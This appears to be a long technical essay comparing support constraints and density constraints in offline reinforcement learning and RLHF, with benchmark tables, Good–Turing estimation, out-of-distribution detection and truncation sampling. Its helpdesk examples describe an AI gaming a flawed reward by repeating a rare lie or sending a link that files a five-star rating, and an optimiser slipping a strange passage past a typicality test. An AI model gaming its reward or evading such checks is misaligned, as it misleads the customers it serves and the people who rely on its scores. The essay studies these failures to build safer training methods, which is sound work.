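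**SVR**, from Mao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the policy alone and changes the values. It pushes the value of every action outside the support down to the lowest value possible, and leaves the others as they are. It does this without sorting actions into the two groups. It adds up a penalty over the whole range of actions, then subtracts the same penalty computed from the recorded actions, reweighted to stand for everything in the support. What remains is the penalty on actions outside it. The method needs density estimates only for actions in the record, where they are easiest to make. (BSPO, a method for language models, applies a similar rule to text.)

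More recent methods build the constraint into the policy's structure. *LASER* (Zhang, So et al., 2026) trains a decoder that turns each point inside a ball into an action resembling the demonstrator's. The agent chooses a point, and for any choice the decoder returns an action the demonstrator might have taken. Any errors in the decoder weaken the constraint.

They also found that staying inside the support isn't enough to make value estimates trustworthy. In a simple navigation task, an agent with a support constraint settled on a false peak in its own value function and got stuck against a wall. Rewarding the agent for varying its choices fixed this. When they changed how densely the decoder's inputs covered the ball, but not the ball itself, the final success rate on one task stayed about the same. This suggests that the benefit came from variety and not from copying the demonstrator's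 frequencies.

### When people agree in some places and differ in others

The strongest case for a support constraint over a density constraint concerns heteroskedastic data, in which behaviour is consistent in some situations and varied in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* gives the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them bad. A good agent should stick closely to what the drivers do at the light and depart from what most of them do when merging.

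A single KL penalty can't always block a mistake and also allow a rare good action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent moves through corridors and rooms. In the corridors the demonstrator goes forward 99% of the time and hits the wall 1% of the time, and a faulty estimate makes hitting the wall look 2 points better. In the rooms she takes the best exit only 4% of the time, and it is worth 1 point more than her other choices. Under the formula π ∝ β·exp(r/λ), the agent mostly goes forward in the corridors only if λ is above 0.44, and mostly takes the best exit only if λ is below 0.31, so no value of λ gets both right. A support threshold between 1% and 4% does, because it forbids hitting the wall and allows the best exit. This works only because she hits the wall less often than she takes the best exit, and if she hit the wall 5% of the time, no threshold could forbid one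 and allow the other.

The same paper builds this kind of maze on a 24-by-16 grid. The demonstrator always heads for the goal in the narrow hallways but usually heads away from it in the wide rooms. Two popular density methods failed, even when tuned with the help of real trials. With a strong constraint they copied the wandering in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit walls in the hallways. **ReDS**, the method the paper proposes, reached the goal 80% of the time. The paper also proves that no single penalty strength can be relied on to give a large improvement if the distance between agent and demonstrator has to vary greatly between situations.

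ReDS modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), which constrains the agent through its value estimates. CQL changes each action's value by −α(π/β − 1), where π and β are the probabilities that the agent and the demonstrator choose that action, and α sets the strength of the constraint. The change doesn't depend on how good the action is. If α is 1 point, an action that the agent chooses 90% of the time and the demonstrator chose 5% of the time loses 17 points, while one that the agent chooses 5% of the time and the demonstrator chose 80% of the time gains about 0.9. ReDS trains an additional model to find actions that are common in the demonstrator's data but poor, and lowers their values too. These actions then no longer pull the agent towards them, while actions outside the support still carry a heavy penalty.

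One experiment compared ReDS with CQL and other methods on new recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to find its way through a maze. Each result is a success score averaged over three runs.

| Recordings | CQL | IQL | BEAR | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 0 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 0 | 53 |
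| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 0 | 45 |

The demonstrator's randomness varied by region in the noisy recordings, and she favoured particular routes in the biased ones. ReDS gained most on the noisy recordings, which were the more uneven of the two. BEAR also uses a support constraint, and its scores of zero show that the advantage belongs to ReDS and not to support constraints in general. The experimenters also picked the best version of each method by testing it in the maze, which a real user with only the recordings could not do.

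The pattern held with a robot arm that worked from camera images. Its success rate in placing an object on a tray rose from 6.5% under CQL to 15.1% under ReDS, while the recorded behaviour succeeded 4% of the time. In a hard sorting task, the arm's success rate rose from 6.1% to 23.1%. In an easier sorting task, whose recordings were much less uneven, the two methods scored 31.2% and 31.4%. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games, using recordings that mixed two or five players.

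### Scores on the standard benchmarks

Most of these papers use D4RL, a collection of recordings. Its scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The locomotion column below is the sum of scores on nine datasets in which simulated robots run or hop, and the AntMaze column is the sum on six in which a simulated ant crosses a maze. The rows from imitation to OSC use scores from the OSC paper, which reports ten runs of its own method and takes most of the other scores from earlier work. The last three rows are from Han and colleagues, whose method, ACPO, adjusts its constraint between support and imitation during training.

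| Method | Type of constraint | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the data | 467 | 92 |
| BCQ | Generated candidates | 602 | 143 |
| CQL | Density, through values | 699 | 218 |
| IQL | Recorded actions only | 692 | 379 |
| SPOT | Density estimate as penalty | 773 | 360 |
| OSC | Support only | 818 | 374 |
| ACPO | Adjustable | 803 | 432 |
| DTQL | Diffusion-based | 798 | 445 |
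| SWG | Diffusion-based | 680 | 451 |

On locomotion overall, OSC beat every method it was compared with. Its biggest gains were on medium-quality recordings, where the most common action isn't the best one. For the hopping robot on these recordings, it scored 101, against 86 for SPOT, 66 for IQL and 53 for imitation. The gains were smaller on recordings that mix medium and expert behaviour, because the common actions there are already close to the best. For one of the three robots, CQL did slightly better than OSC.

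The support constraint has no clear lead on AntMaze. IQL is 4 points ahead of OSC, well within the run-to-run variation, and the diffusion-based methods are ahead of ACPO. Han and colleagues attribute this to the long chains of decisions the mazes require. They also report results on a set of kitchen tasks, where SPOT scored 0 on both datasets, while IQL totalled 99 and CQL 101.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because scores for the same method vary between papers. Han and colleagues report a total of 317 for CQL on the same six AntMaze datasets, 99 points more than the OSC paper does. That difference is larger than the gap between most of the leading methods.

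BEAR, an early support-constraint method, did badly when other people ran it. In the SVR paper, total scores over the nine locomotion datasets were 309 for BEAR, 465 for plain imitation and 823 for SVR. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced BEAR, had reported that it beat its rivals by a wide margin on medium-quality data. Even in their own tests, a KL constraint did well on recordings of optimal behaviour and lost to BEAR's MMD constraint only when the recordings were worse.

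*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* explains why density methods do so well on D4RL. Most D4RL recordings come from programs whose randomness is similar in every situation. The paper measures unevenness as the standard deviation, across situations, of the distance between agent and demonstrator. Two D4RL maze datasets scored 2 on this measure, while the new noisy recordings scored 18. On data as even as D4RL's, a single well-chosen penalty strength is good enough, and ReDS did about as well as the density methods.

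More recently, Han and colleagues compared a constraint that adjusts itself during training with versions fixed at a support constraint, at a KL penalty and near plain imitation, keeping the value learning the same. Across six datasets, the self-adjusting version did best. It usually tightened the constraint early in training, when the value estimates were poor, and relaxed it as they improved. This suggests that the best constraint depends on how far the estimates can be trusted at the time, and that a support limit is most useful late in training.

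Zhang and colleagues tested LASER on 40 combinations of task and recording from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark for movement and object handling. Half the recordings were clean and half were noisy. LASER achieved the best average success rate, or came within 5% of it, in 34 of the 40. It used the same settings throughout, while several rivals had settings tuned to each environment. On the noisy recordings, where theory predicts that a support constraint has an advantage, LASER and ReFORM, another method that works only within the support, had the two highest average success rates.

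### What the scores leave out about danger

In nearly all of these tests, a higher score means better behaviour. The ant either reaches the goal or it doesn't, so the reward has no flaw for the agent to exploit. An agent can succeed on these benchmarks by taking a rare recorded action far more often than the demonstrator did, but the same freedom lets an AI with a flawed proxy repeat a rare lie. Support constraints outperform density constraints on poor recordings, but this is not evidence that they are safer.

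The word "safe" can mislead here. STR's guarantee of "safe policy improvement" limits how far the agent's expected reward can fall at each update, but it doesn't limit harm that the reward doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues warn in *LASER* that support constraints alone do not guarantee safe behaviour, because the recordings may contain unsafe actions and the decoder can make mistakes. They recommend safety checks and monitoring before deploying such a policy on a physical robot.

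*DexDICE* (2026) comes closer to a safety test because it measures cost as well as reward. It uses one set of demonstrations that shows how to perform the task well but may be unsafe, and another that shows how to behave safely but may be slow or clumsy. The experiments varied the quality of both sets, placed the forbidden zones at random, solved each problem exactly and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. A density constraint towards the safe demonstrations made the agent copy their clumsiness too. A support constraint kept the agent to the places the safe demonstrators went and let it perform well there, even when those demonstrators were poor at the task.

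The result depends on demonstrators whose safe behaviour shows where the danger is. Solving the problem exactly also avoids the errors that come from estimating support from limited data. The danger in these tests depends on where the agent goes, while the harm from the helpdesk worker's occasional lie depends on how often the AI repeats it.

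## How can support be estimated from a finite set of demonstrations?

Most of the offline methods had to estimate from a finite record which actions the demonstrator might take. In the easiest case, a demonstrator faces exactly the same situation n times and chooses independently each time, with the same probabilities. What can an engineer conclude about an action that never appears?

### What a missing action proves

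If the demonstrator takes an action with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n demonstrations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if an action never appears in n demonstrations, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 demonstrations the bound is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. Showing that an action is rarer than one in a million takes about three million demonstrations of the same situation. A helpdesk worker who handled the same complaint 100 times a day, 250 days a year, would need 120 years to produce that many.

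As demonstrations accumulate without a given action, the upper bound on its probability shrinks but never reaches zero. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries. Burglary there is at most rare, but without reports from the remaining residents, nobody can conclude that there was none. Ruling out an action is harder with a demonstrator, who can always face the situation again, than with a city, where every resident could eventually be asked.

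The 3/n bound also applies only to a single action chosen in advance. A thousand unseen actions could each have a probability below the bound and together make up a large part of what the demonstrator does.

### How much behaviour is missing

The **missing mass** is the total probability of all the actions that have not yet appeared, or equivalently the chance that the next demonstration shows a new action. The usual estimate, called Good–Turing, is the number of actions seen exactly once divided by the number of demonstrations. If 300 actions appear exactly once in 10,000 demonstrations, the missing mass is about 3%.

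This works because each observation was equally likely to have come last. The last observation is new only if its action appears nowhere else in the record. That is true of 300 of the 10,000 observations, so the next one should have about a 3% chance of being new. The method makes no assumption about how many actions exist or how common each one is, but it does assume that choices are independent and drawn from fixed probabilities. That assumption fails if the worker learns on the job or the employer changes the refund policy.

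In simulations with two known distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate of the missing mass stayed close to the truth and became steadier as the data grew. The general guarantee is weaker, with an error of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on using AI for discovery. For 10,000 demonstrations that is about one percentage point, which is acceptable for an estimate of 3%. Under this kind of guarantee, estimating the missing mass to within one in a million would take roughly a trillion demonstrations.

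The estimate can also be too low. If a worker phones 1% of customers and refunds the rest, a log of 100 cases may well contain only refunds. No action then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true probability of an action missing from the log is 1%. The confidence intervals that *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) examines don't help here, because they contain only zero when the estimate is zero.

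When the sample is small, a single observation can change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning, and three groups had only one answer, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. The paper set the true figure at 21% for the example. A sixteenth answer would have moved the estimate to 25% if it was new, and to 12.5% if it repeated one of the three. The paper's correction pulls the estimate towards 50% when one-off observations dominate, but here it moves the estimate only to 20.4%.

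Good–Turing gives no clue to what the missing actions are. A missing mass of 3% could be a few hundred actions that each have a chance of about one in 10,000, or 30,000 actions at one in a million. Some will be good ideas and some will be slips or thefts. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, forecasts how many new actions more data would reveal. If Φ₁ actions appear once, Φ₂ appear twice and so on, then t·n further demonstrations should reveal

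t·Φ₁ − t²·Φ₂ + t³·Φ₃ − …

new actions. With invented counts of 300, 100, 50, 30 and so on, doubling the data (t = 1) gives 300 − 100 + 50 − 30 + …, which settles near 230. At t = 2 the sum begins 600 − 400 + 400 − 480, and the terms keep growing. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable once t is above 1. A record can therefore support a forecast about as far ahead as its own length, and not much further.

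### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule that uses a finite record to decide which actions are in the demonstrator's support can make two kinds of error. It can exclude a rare action that the demonstrator would take, or include an action that she would never take.

An action with probability one in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 demonstrations, and a rule that admits only recorded actions then excludes it. With 30,000 demonstrations the chance falls to 5%. Setting a probability threshold ε doesn't avoid the problem, because a few sightings give only a rough estimate of an action's probability. An action seen once in 10,000 demonstrations could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

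An engineer can exclude fewer legitimate actions by allowing any action that resembles a recorded one, but this will also allow some actions that no human would take.

Wrongly admitting an action is much worse than wrongly excluding one. In the helpdesk example, if the rule wrongly excludes the follow-up phone call, the AI falls back on the plain refund, and the only loss is a drop in the average rating from 4.8 to 4.2. If the rule wrongly admits the link that files a five-star rating, the AI sends it in every conversation, because an optimiser repeats any mistake that raises its score.

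An error rate measured on randomly chosen actions is a poor guide, because the AI does not choose its actions at random. Suppose a rule rejects 99.9% of a million actions that the demonstrator would never take. It still admits a thousand, and the AI takes whichever of those scores best. Such mistakes matter less under a density constraint, which also limits how often the AI can take a wrongly admitted action.

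### Situations that never repeat

The discussion so far has assumed that the same situation recurs many times, which rarely happens. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a customer can distinguish more than a million situations, so a log of 10,000 complaints may contain 10,000 different situations with one reply in each. If each pair of situation and reply counts as a separate type, every type appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100%.

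Estimating support requires treating some situations as similar and pooling what the demonstrator did in them, so the estimate depends on how they are pooled. Vipulanandan and colleagues grouped the 15 answers by meaning and got an estimate of 20%. If they had grouped them by exact wording, and no two answers used the same words, they would have got 100%. If they had counted every answer that named a country as one kind, they would have got zero. The record alone doesn't determine which grouping is right, because someone has to choose the grouping before counting.

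A designer may write down the categories of similar situations, or a neural network may learn them from its data and objective without anyone choosing them explicitly. Either way, the categories can decide whether an action counts as human. If "refund requests" is one category, a refund to someone who never bought anything is well within the worker's support, but if the categories are too fine, almost nothing is. Zhang and colleagues criticise methods that allow only a small neighbourhood around each recorded action for being too restrictive in this way, arguing that the best policy probably lies in parts of the space that the record doesn't cover.

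### Density as a test of novelty

A density model pools the demonstrations automatically. Engineers train a generative network on them, and it can then assign a likelihood to any action in any situation, recorded or not. Actions whose likelihood is above a threshold count as supported, which is roughly how SPOT works. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs get low likelihoods, and researchers first saw this assumption fail badly with images.

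Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of photograph they had trained on. They needed 3.46 bits per dimension (bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values) to encode the animals and vehicles but 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The gap is about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the typical house number had a density about 2 to the power 3,300 times higher. Three different kinds of generative model made the same mistake, and images of a single flat colour received even higher likelihoods.

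Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the set of animals and vehicles. The two sets have about the same average colours, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie near the middle of the region the model has learned, where density is high. A model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher density to the animals and vehicles.

One might hope that better models would cure this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model wouldn't, because density depends on how one writes the data down. If f is an invertible change of representation, the density of the rewritten point is

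p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|,

where the bottom term is the amount by which f stretches the space around x. Spreading points apart lowers their density, and squeezing them together raises it.

Whether a density threshold excludes an action can depend on how the action is measured. Suppose a worker gives refunds spread evenly between 1 and 100 dollars. Every refund has the same density when measured in dollars, but a 100-dollar refund has 100 times the density of a 1-dollar refund when measured by the logarithm of the amount. A threshold could therefore exclude small refunds on the logarithmic scale and none on the dollar scale, even though her behaviour is the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove the much stronger result that, for nearly any assignment of scores to points, some invertible transformation of the data makes the densities equal to those scores. A transformation can therefore completely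 reverse the ranking of points from normal to abnormal.

The ε-support depends on a density threshold, so it changes with the units used to describe the actions. This matters a good deal for support constraints on continuous actions, such as robot movements. Strict support doesn't change with the units, since a density of zero stays zero however the data are rewritten. But nobody can measure strict support, and density models spread some probability everywhere, so engineers have to compute the ε-support instead.

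Two repairs remove the dependence on units. One can divide by a second density that describes how abnormal points are distributed, because the stretching then cancels. Or one can use probabilities of whole regions instead of densities at points. Le Lan and Dinh point out that both require a judgement from outside the data, either a guess about what the anomalies look like or a choice of regions. That is the question of what counts as similar again. (They expect similar trouble in text, where the choice of units includes how one cuts it into tokens.)

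In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the centre is the densest point, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it. **Typicality tests** therefore accept a point only if its log-density is close to the distribution's average, and reject points that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Such a test would reject the flat-colour images. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from a typicality test, even on single images, with house numbers and flat colours among the unfamiliar sets.

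However, a point can have an average density and still be nothing like the data. Le Lan and Dinh also show that transforming the data to fill a box evenly makes every point pass the test. The test also fits poorly with the idea of support, because a person who takes the likeliest option in each of a thousand small choices has done something very atypical but still within her support.

### Random networks and disagreement

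Some methods estimate support without estimating density, by measuring how well a network has learned a region. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) starts with a neural network with fixed random weights. It trains a second network to predict the first one's outputs, using only the situations and actions in an expert's demonstrations. The second network predicts well near the demonstrated situations and actions. Elsewhere it has no training data, so its error is usually large. The method converts this error into a reward, exp(−σ × error), where the constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. An agent that maximises the reward stays near what the expert does.

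The method matched or beat its rivals on a range of imitation tasks, including simulated driving. It is less reliable as a test of support, because a predictor that fits perfectly has zero error on every action in the support but can also have zero error on an action outside it. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over several random networks. A powerful enough predictor might also learn the random network exactly and have no error anywhere, though they didn't see this happen with ordinary training. They add that if the expert acts with some randomness, the support may cover every possible action, and even a perfect estimate of it would then be useless as a guide.

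Later work found practical limits. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that performance suffers when expert data are sparse, which is when an estimate of support is most needed. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) says the method may perform poorly when the agent's initial behaviour is far from the expert's. To address this, it estimates the agent's distribution as well as the expert's.

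Engineers can also train an ensemble of models on the same demonstrations and treat an action as unfamiliar if the models disagree about it. Nalisnick and colleagues instead averaged the likelihoods of five models, and the average was still higher for images of house numbers than for images like the training data. Measuring disagreement is a better use of an ensemble, but it misses errors that all the models share.

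Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Disagreement between models measures uncertainty about their parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the models are trained on more data of the same kind, and in the limit they all agree, even about inputs unlike anything they have seen. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, with an estimate of its uncertainty about its parameters. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting other kinds of image. If the same holds for demonstrations, collecting more of them would make disagreement less reliable as a warning that an input is unfamiliar.

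### Do newer detectors do better?

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes likelihood as an unreliable sign of novelty, and Li and colleagues found cases where improving a density model made detection worse. In their simple illustration, familiar data cluster around 0 and unfamiliar data around 2, with the same spread. An accurate model, centred on 0, assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although the unfamiliar points are nearly all on the right. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would separate the two groups better. The useful quantity is how much likelier a point is under the unfamiliar source than under the familiar one, which can't be computed from a model of the familiar data alone.

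Most detectors in the study use an image classifier's confidence or its internal features. Across 14 classifiers, confidence tests that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Adding a "none of these" category helped only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar images the network saw later. For instance, a network that had learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "none of these" examples, could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. A list of forbidden actions would presumably have the same weakness, and a support constraint was attractive because nobody had to write such a list.

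Larger pretrained models do help with detecting out-of-distribution data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits two very different detectors to the internal features of large pretrained vision and language models. One measures the distance from the centre of the familiar data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. The other trains a small diffusion model to detect abnormal local patterns. Both detectors improved as the pretrained models got better, and the gap between them nearly disappeared. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, since detection depended mostly on the representation and little on the test applied to it.

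On a hard pair of image sets, the diffusion detector scored 94.3%, which is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. It therefore misorders about one pair in 18. Li and colleagues had found errors that shrink only slowly with scale. On one difficult set, even a classifier trained on the unfamiliar images themselves, with features from the largest model they tried, scored more than 5 points below perfect.

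These benchmarks also draw their unfamiliar images from fixed collections, without choosing images to exploit the detector's mistakes. An AI under a support constraint chooses its own actions, and if the detector wrongly accepts a high-scoring action, training will tend to find it. A detector that is right 94% of the time on a benchmark may therefore do much worse when used to constrain an optimiser.

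## How is support estimated and enforced when the actions are text?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because it raises e to the power of each token's finite score, which yields a positive number, and divides by the total. If support means every text with nonzero probability, it therefore excludes nothing, so someone has to choose a probability threshold.

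The tiny probabilities also add up. If 50,000 absurd tokens each have a one-in-a-million chance, the model picks one of them at 5% of steps, or about five times in a 100-token reply. Engineers ran into this problem before support constraints for language models existed. Their solution, truncation sampling, sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

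### Recovering the true support from a smoothed model

Truncation began as a way to make text read better, but Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain it as an attempt to estimate support. They treat the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

P_model = λ · P\* + (1 − λ) · Q.

Here P\* is the true distribution of the text that the model learned from, Q is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. A model acquires something like Q because the training loss for each token that appears is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model that can't be sure which tokens are impossible does best to give every token a little probability. Truncation is meant to remove this extra probability and keep only the tokens that P\* allows.

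The mixture implies two rules. The first sets an absolute limit on the probability of a token outside the true support, which must be very small because it comes only from Q. If Q never exceeds the uniform probability by more than 10%, λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the limit is 1.1 × 0.2 / 50,000, or about 4 in a million, and any token above it must be in the support. The second sets a relative limit. Hewitt and colleagues assume less smoothing where many continuations are plausible, so a token outside the support has a probability of at most α·exp(−h), where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats and α is a constant. They admit that this is probably their weakest assumption.

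The common truncation rules differ in how they choose the allowed set:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k likeliest | k is the same whether two words or ten thousand are plausible |
| Top-p | The smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p | Drops plausible tokens when one token dominates |
| Typical decoding | Tokens whose −log p is closest to the entropy, until they add up to p | Can drop the likeliest token |
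| Min-p | Tokens at least a fixed fraction as likely as the likeliest | Admits noise at high temperature |
| ε-sampling | Tokens above a fixed probability ε | Too strict where many words are plausible |
| η-sampling | Tokens above the smaller of ε and √ε·exp(−h) | Relies on the entropy assumption |

After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p with p at 0.95 and min-p with a fraction of 5% both keep only "is", so the model can never write "My name was". A fixed probability cutoff, ε, of 0.0003 keeps the other plausible words, but it is far too strict after "The", where top-p allows more than ten thousand continuations. Hewitt and colleagues proposed η-sampling, which lowers the cutoff when entropy is high, to handle both cases. With ε at 0.0009, the cutoff stays at 0.0009 until the entropy passes about 3.5 nats, the entropy of 33 equally likely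 words. It then falls, reaching 0.00003 at 7 nats, or about 1,100 equally likely words. Human readers found long documents from η-sampling more plausible than those from earlier rules.

A single token from outside the support can spoil everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a simple model that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences, mixed with a little uniform noise. The model writes sensibly until the noise supplies a word. The new context is then missing from its counts, so it samples only from the noise and produces nonsense.

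In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) prove that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero true probability, but that it must then also discard some tokens that people do use. They also prove that certain tokens are in the true support even when their estimated probability is low, using the errors caused by the softmax bottleneck, a limit on which distributions a model's last layer can represent. A pilot method based on this outperformed its threshold-based counterparts when sampling was close to always taking the likeliest token.

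Even if P\* were recovered perfectly, it would describe everyone who wrote the training text, including novelists, spammers and fraudsters. A developer who wants to restrict actions to the support of one trusted helpdesk team has to train the imitator on that team's replies, which provide far less data.

### Which rules people use now

*Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (December 2025) describes top-k and top-p as the two widely used truncation schemes. Most newer rules try to make truncation less sensitive to temperature, a setting that divides all the scores before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) points out that top-p and min-p then admit many low-quality tokens. For example, suppose a token is 0.02% as likely as the top one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the ratio becomes its square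 root, 1.4%, so a min-p rule with a fraction of 1% now admits the token. *Min-k Sampling* proposes cutting at a sharp drop in the sorted scores, because changing the temperature doesn't move the drop.

A support constraint has the same weakness if it applies its threshold after temperature scaling. The safe order is to compute the allowed set from the imitator's unaltered probabilities and then apply the temperature.

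At ordinary temperatures, truncation seems to matter little for accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared six truncation settings with plain sampling for three small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. At a temperature of 1, the 18 differences ranged from −4.5 to +3.3 points, and only two were statistically distinguishable from zero, one positive and one negative.

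Truncation is also used in training. In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trains with only its K highest-scoring tokens available at each step. This has the form of a support constraint, but the reference is the model's own previous version, so the allowed set changes with the model and can drift away from anything a person would write.

### Why a threshold on whole texts fails

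Checking each token against a threshold reveals little about the reply as a whole, but requiring the whole text to have a probability of at least ε also fails, because probability falls with length. Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.44 per token for one small reasoning model. If that figure is in nats, an ordinary 1,000-token answer from the model has a probability of about e^−440, or 10^−191. A threshold of one in a million on whole texts would reject nearly every ordinary answer longer than about 30 tokens, yet it would allow a short insult that the model produces once in 100,000 replies.

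The typicality test described earlier for images does better because it accepts the typical set, the texts whose total log-probability is close to the average for their length. Suppose a writer has two choices for each token and makes the usual one 90% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.325 nats per token. A 1,000-token text will contain about 100 unusual choices, and about 95% of texts will contain between 81 and 119. The likeliest text has no unusual choices and a probability of 10^−46. Each text with 100 unusual choices has a probability of 10^−141, but there are about 10^140 such texts, so the writer almost always produces a text with about that many unusual choices and almost never the likeliest one.

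The typical set adjusts for length, but an optimiser can still include a very strange passage and pass the test, because the test checks only the total of −log p. In the example, that total is normally about 325 nats, with a standard deviation of 21. Suppose the AI adds a passage that the writer would produce once in 10^22 attempts. That adds about 50 nats, enough to look suspicious. But the total falls by 2.2 nats each time the AI makes the usual choice elsewhere in the text where the writer would have made the unusual one, so 23 such substitutions bring it back to normal.

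Practical methods therefore usually test each token in its context. Every token can pass even when the full text is extremely improbable, as with the plans described earlier.

A per-token threshold also excludes more human writing than it appears to. If the tokens below the threshold make up 0.1% of what people write at each step, only 37% of 1,000-token human texts contain none of them. If they make up 1%, the share falls to 0.004%, so almost no human text of that length would pass, although the AI can still write good text. The excluded share at each step corresponds to the missing mass in a finite record, except that the designer chooses it.

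### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), the most direct use of a support constraint in training language models. BSPO addresses a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. As training continues, the language model's responses become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable.

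BSPO defines β as the next-token distribution in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if β gives it a probability above zero in its context, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

The method changes the Bellman operator, which is the rule that updates the value of an action from the value of what follows. The new rule sets

Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if β(a|s) > 0,

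Q(s, a) to Q_min otherwise.

E averages over the next tokens a′ that the current policy would choose. Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever. An unsupported token therefore gets a value no higher than any other token's, whatever score the reward model would have given the finished response, so the next update moves probability away from it.

Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single set of values, and that a policy choosing the highest-valued tokens soon uses only supported ones. From then on, the constraint has no effect on the values of supported tokens, so the method doesn't penalise the policy for often taking a supported token that is rare. If β is known exactly, the policy improves at every step until it is the best one within the support. SVR, described earlier for control tasks, changes values in the same way.

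In practice β has to be estimated. Dai and colleagues keep the reward model's ability to predict the next token and train both this and the reward on the preference data, so one network supplies both β̂ and the score. Because β̂ is never zero, they count a token as supported if its estimated probability is above 0.0001. They also tried thresholds from 0.001 down to 0.0000001. Training worked well at 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, and improved more slowly at the two extremes. They suggest that the highest threshold excluded some legitimate tokens and the lowest let in some that the reward model couldn't evaluate. The size of the penalty mattered much less, provided it was below any value the policy could earn.

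One experiment tested whether unsupported responses mislead the reward model, using responses that a language model produced during ordinary training. Each was paired with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and a larger "gold" model determined which of the two was better. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Two repetitions gave 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. The gap appeared in all three runs, but the reward model still misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs, so staying within the support doesn't make it accurate.

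The main experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and used reward models of three sizes. Under most of the other methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. Under BSPO both rose. In a more realistic test, GPT-4o took the place of human judges and compared responses with those of the starting model:

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
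|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

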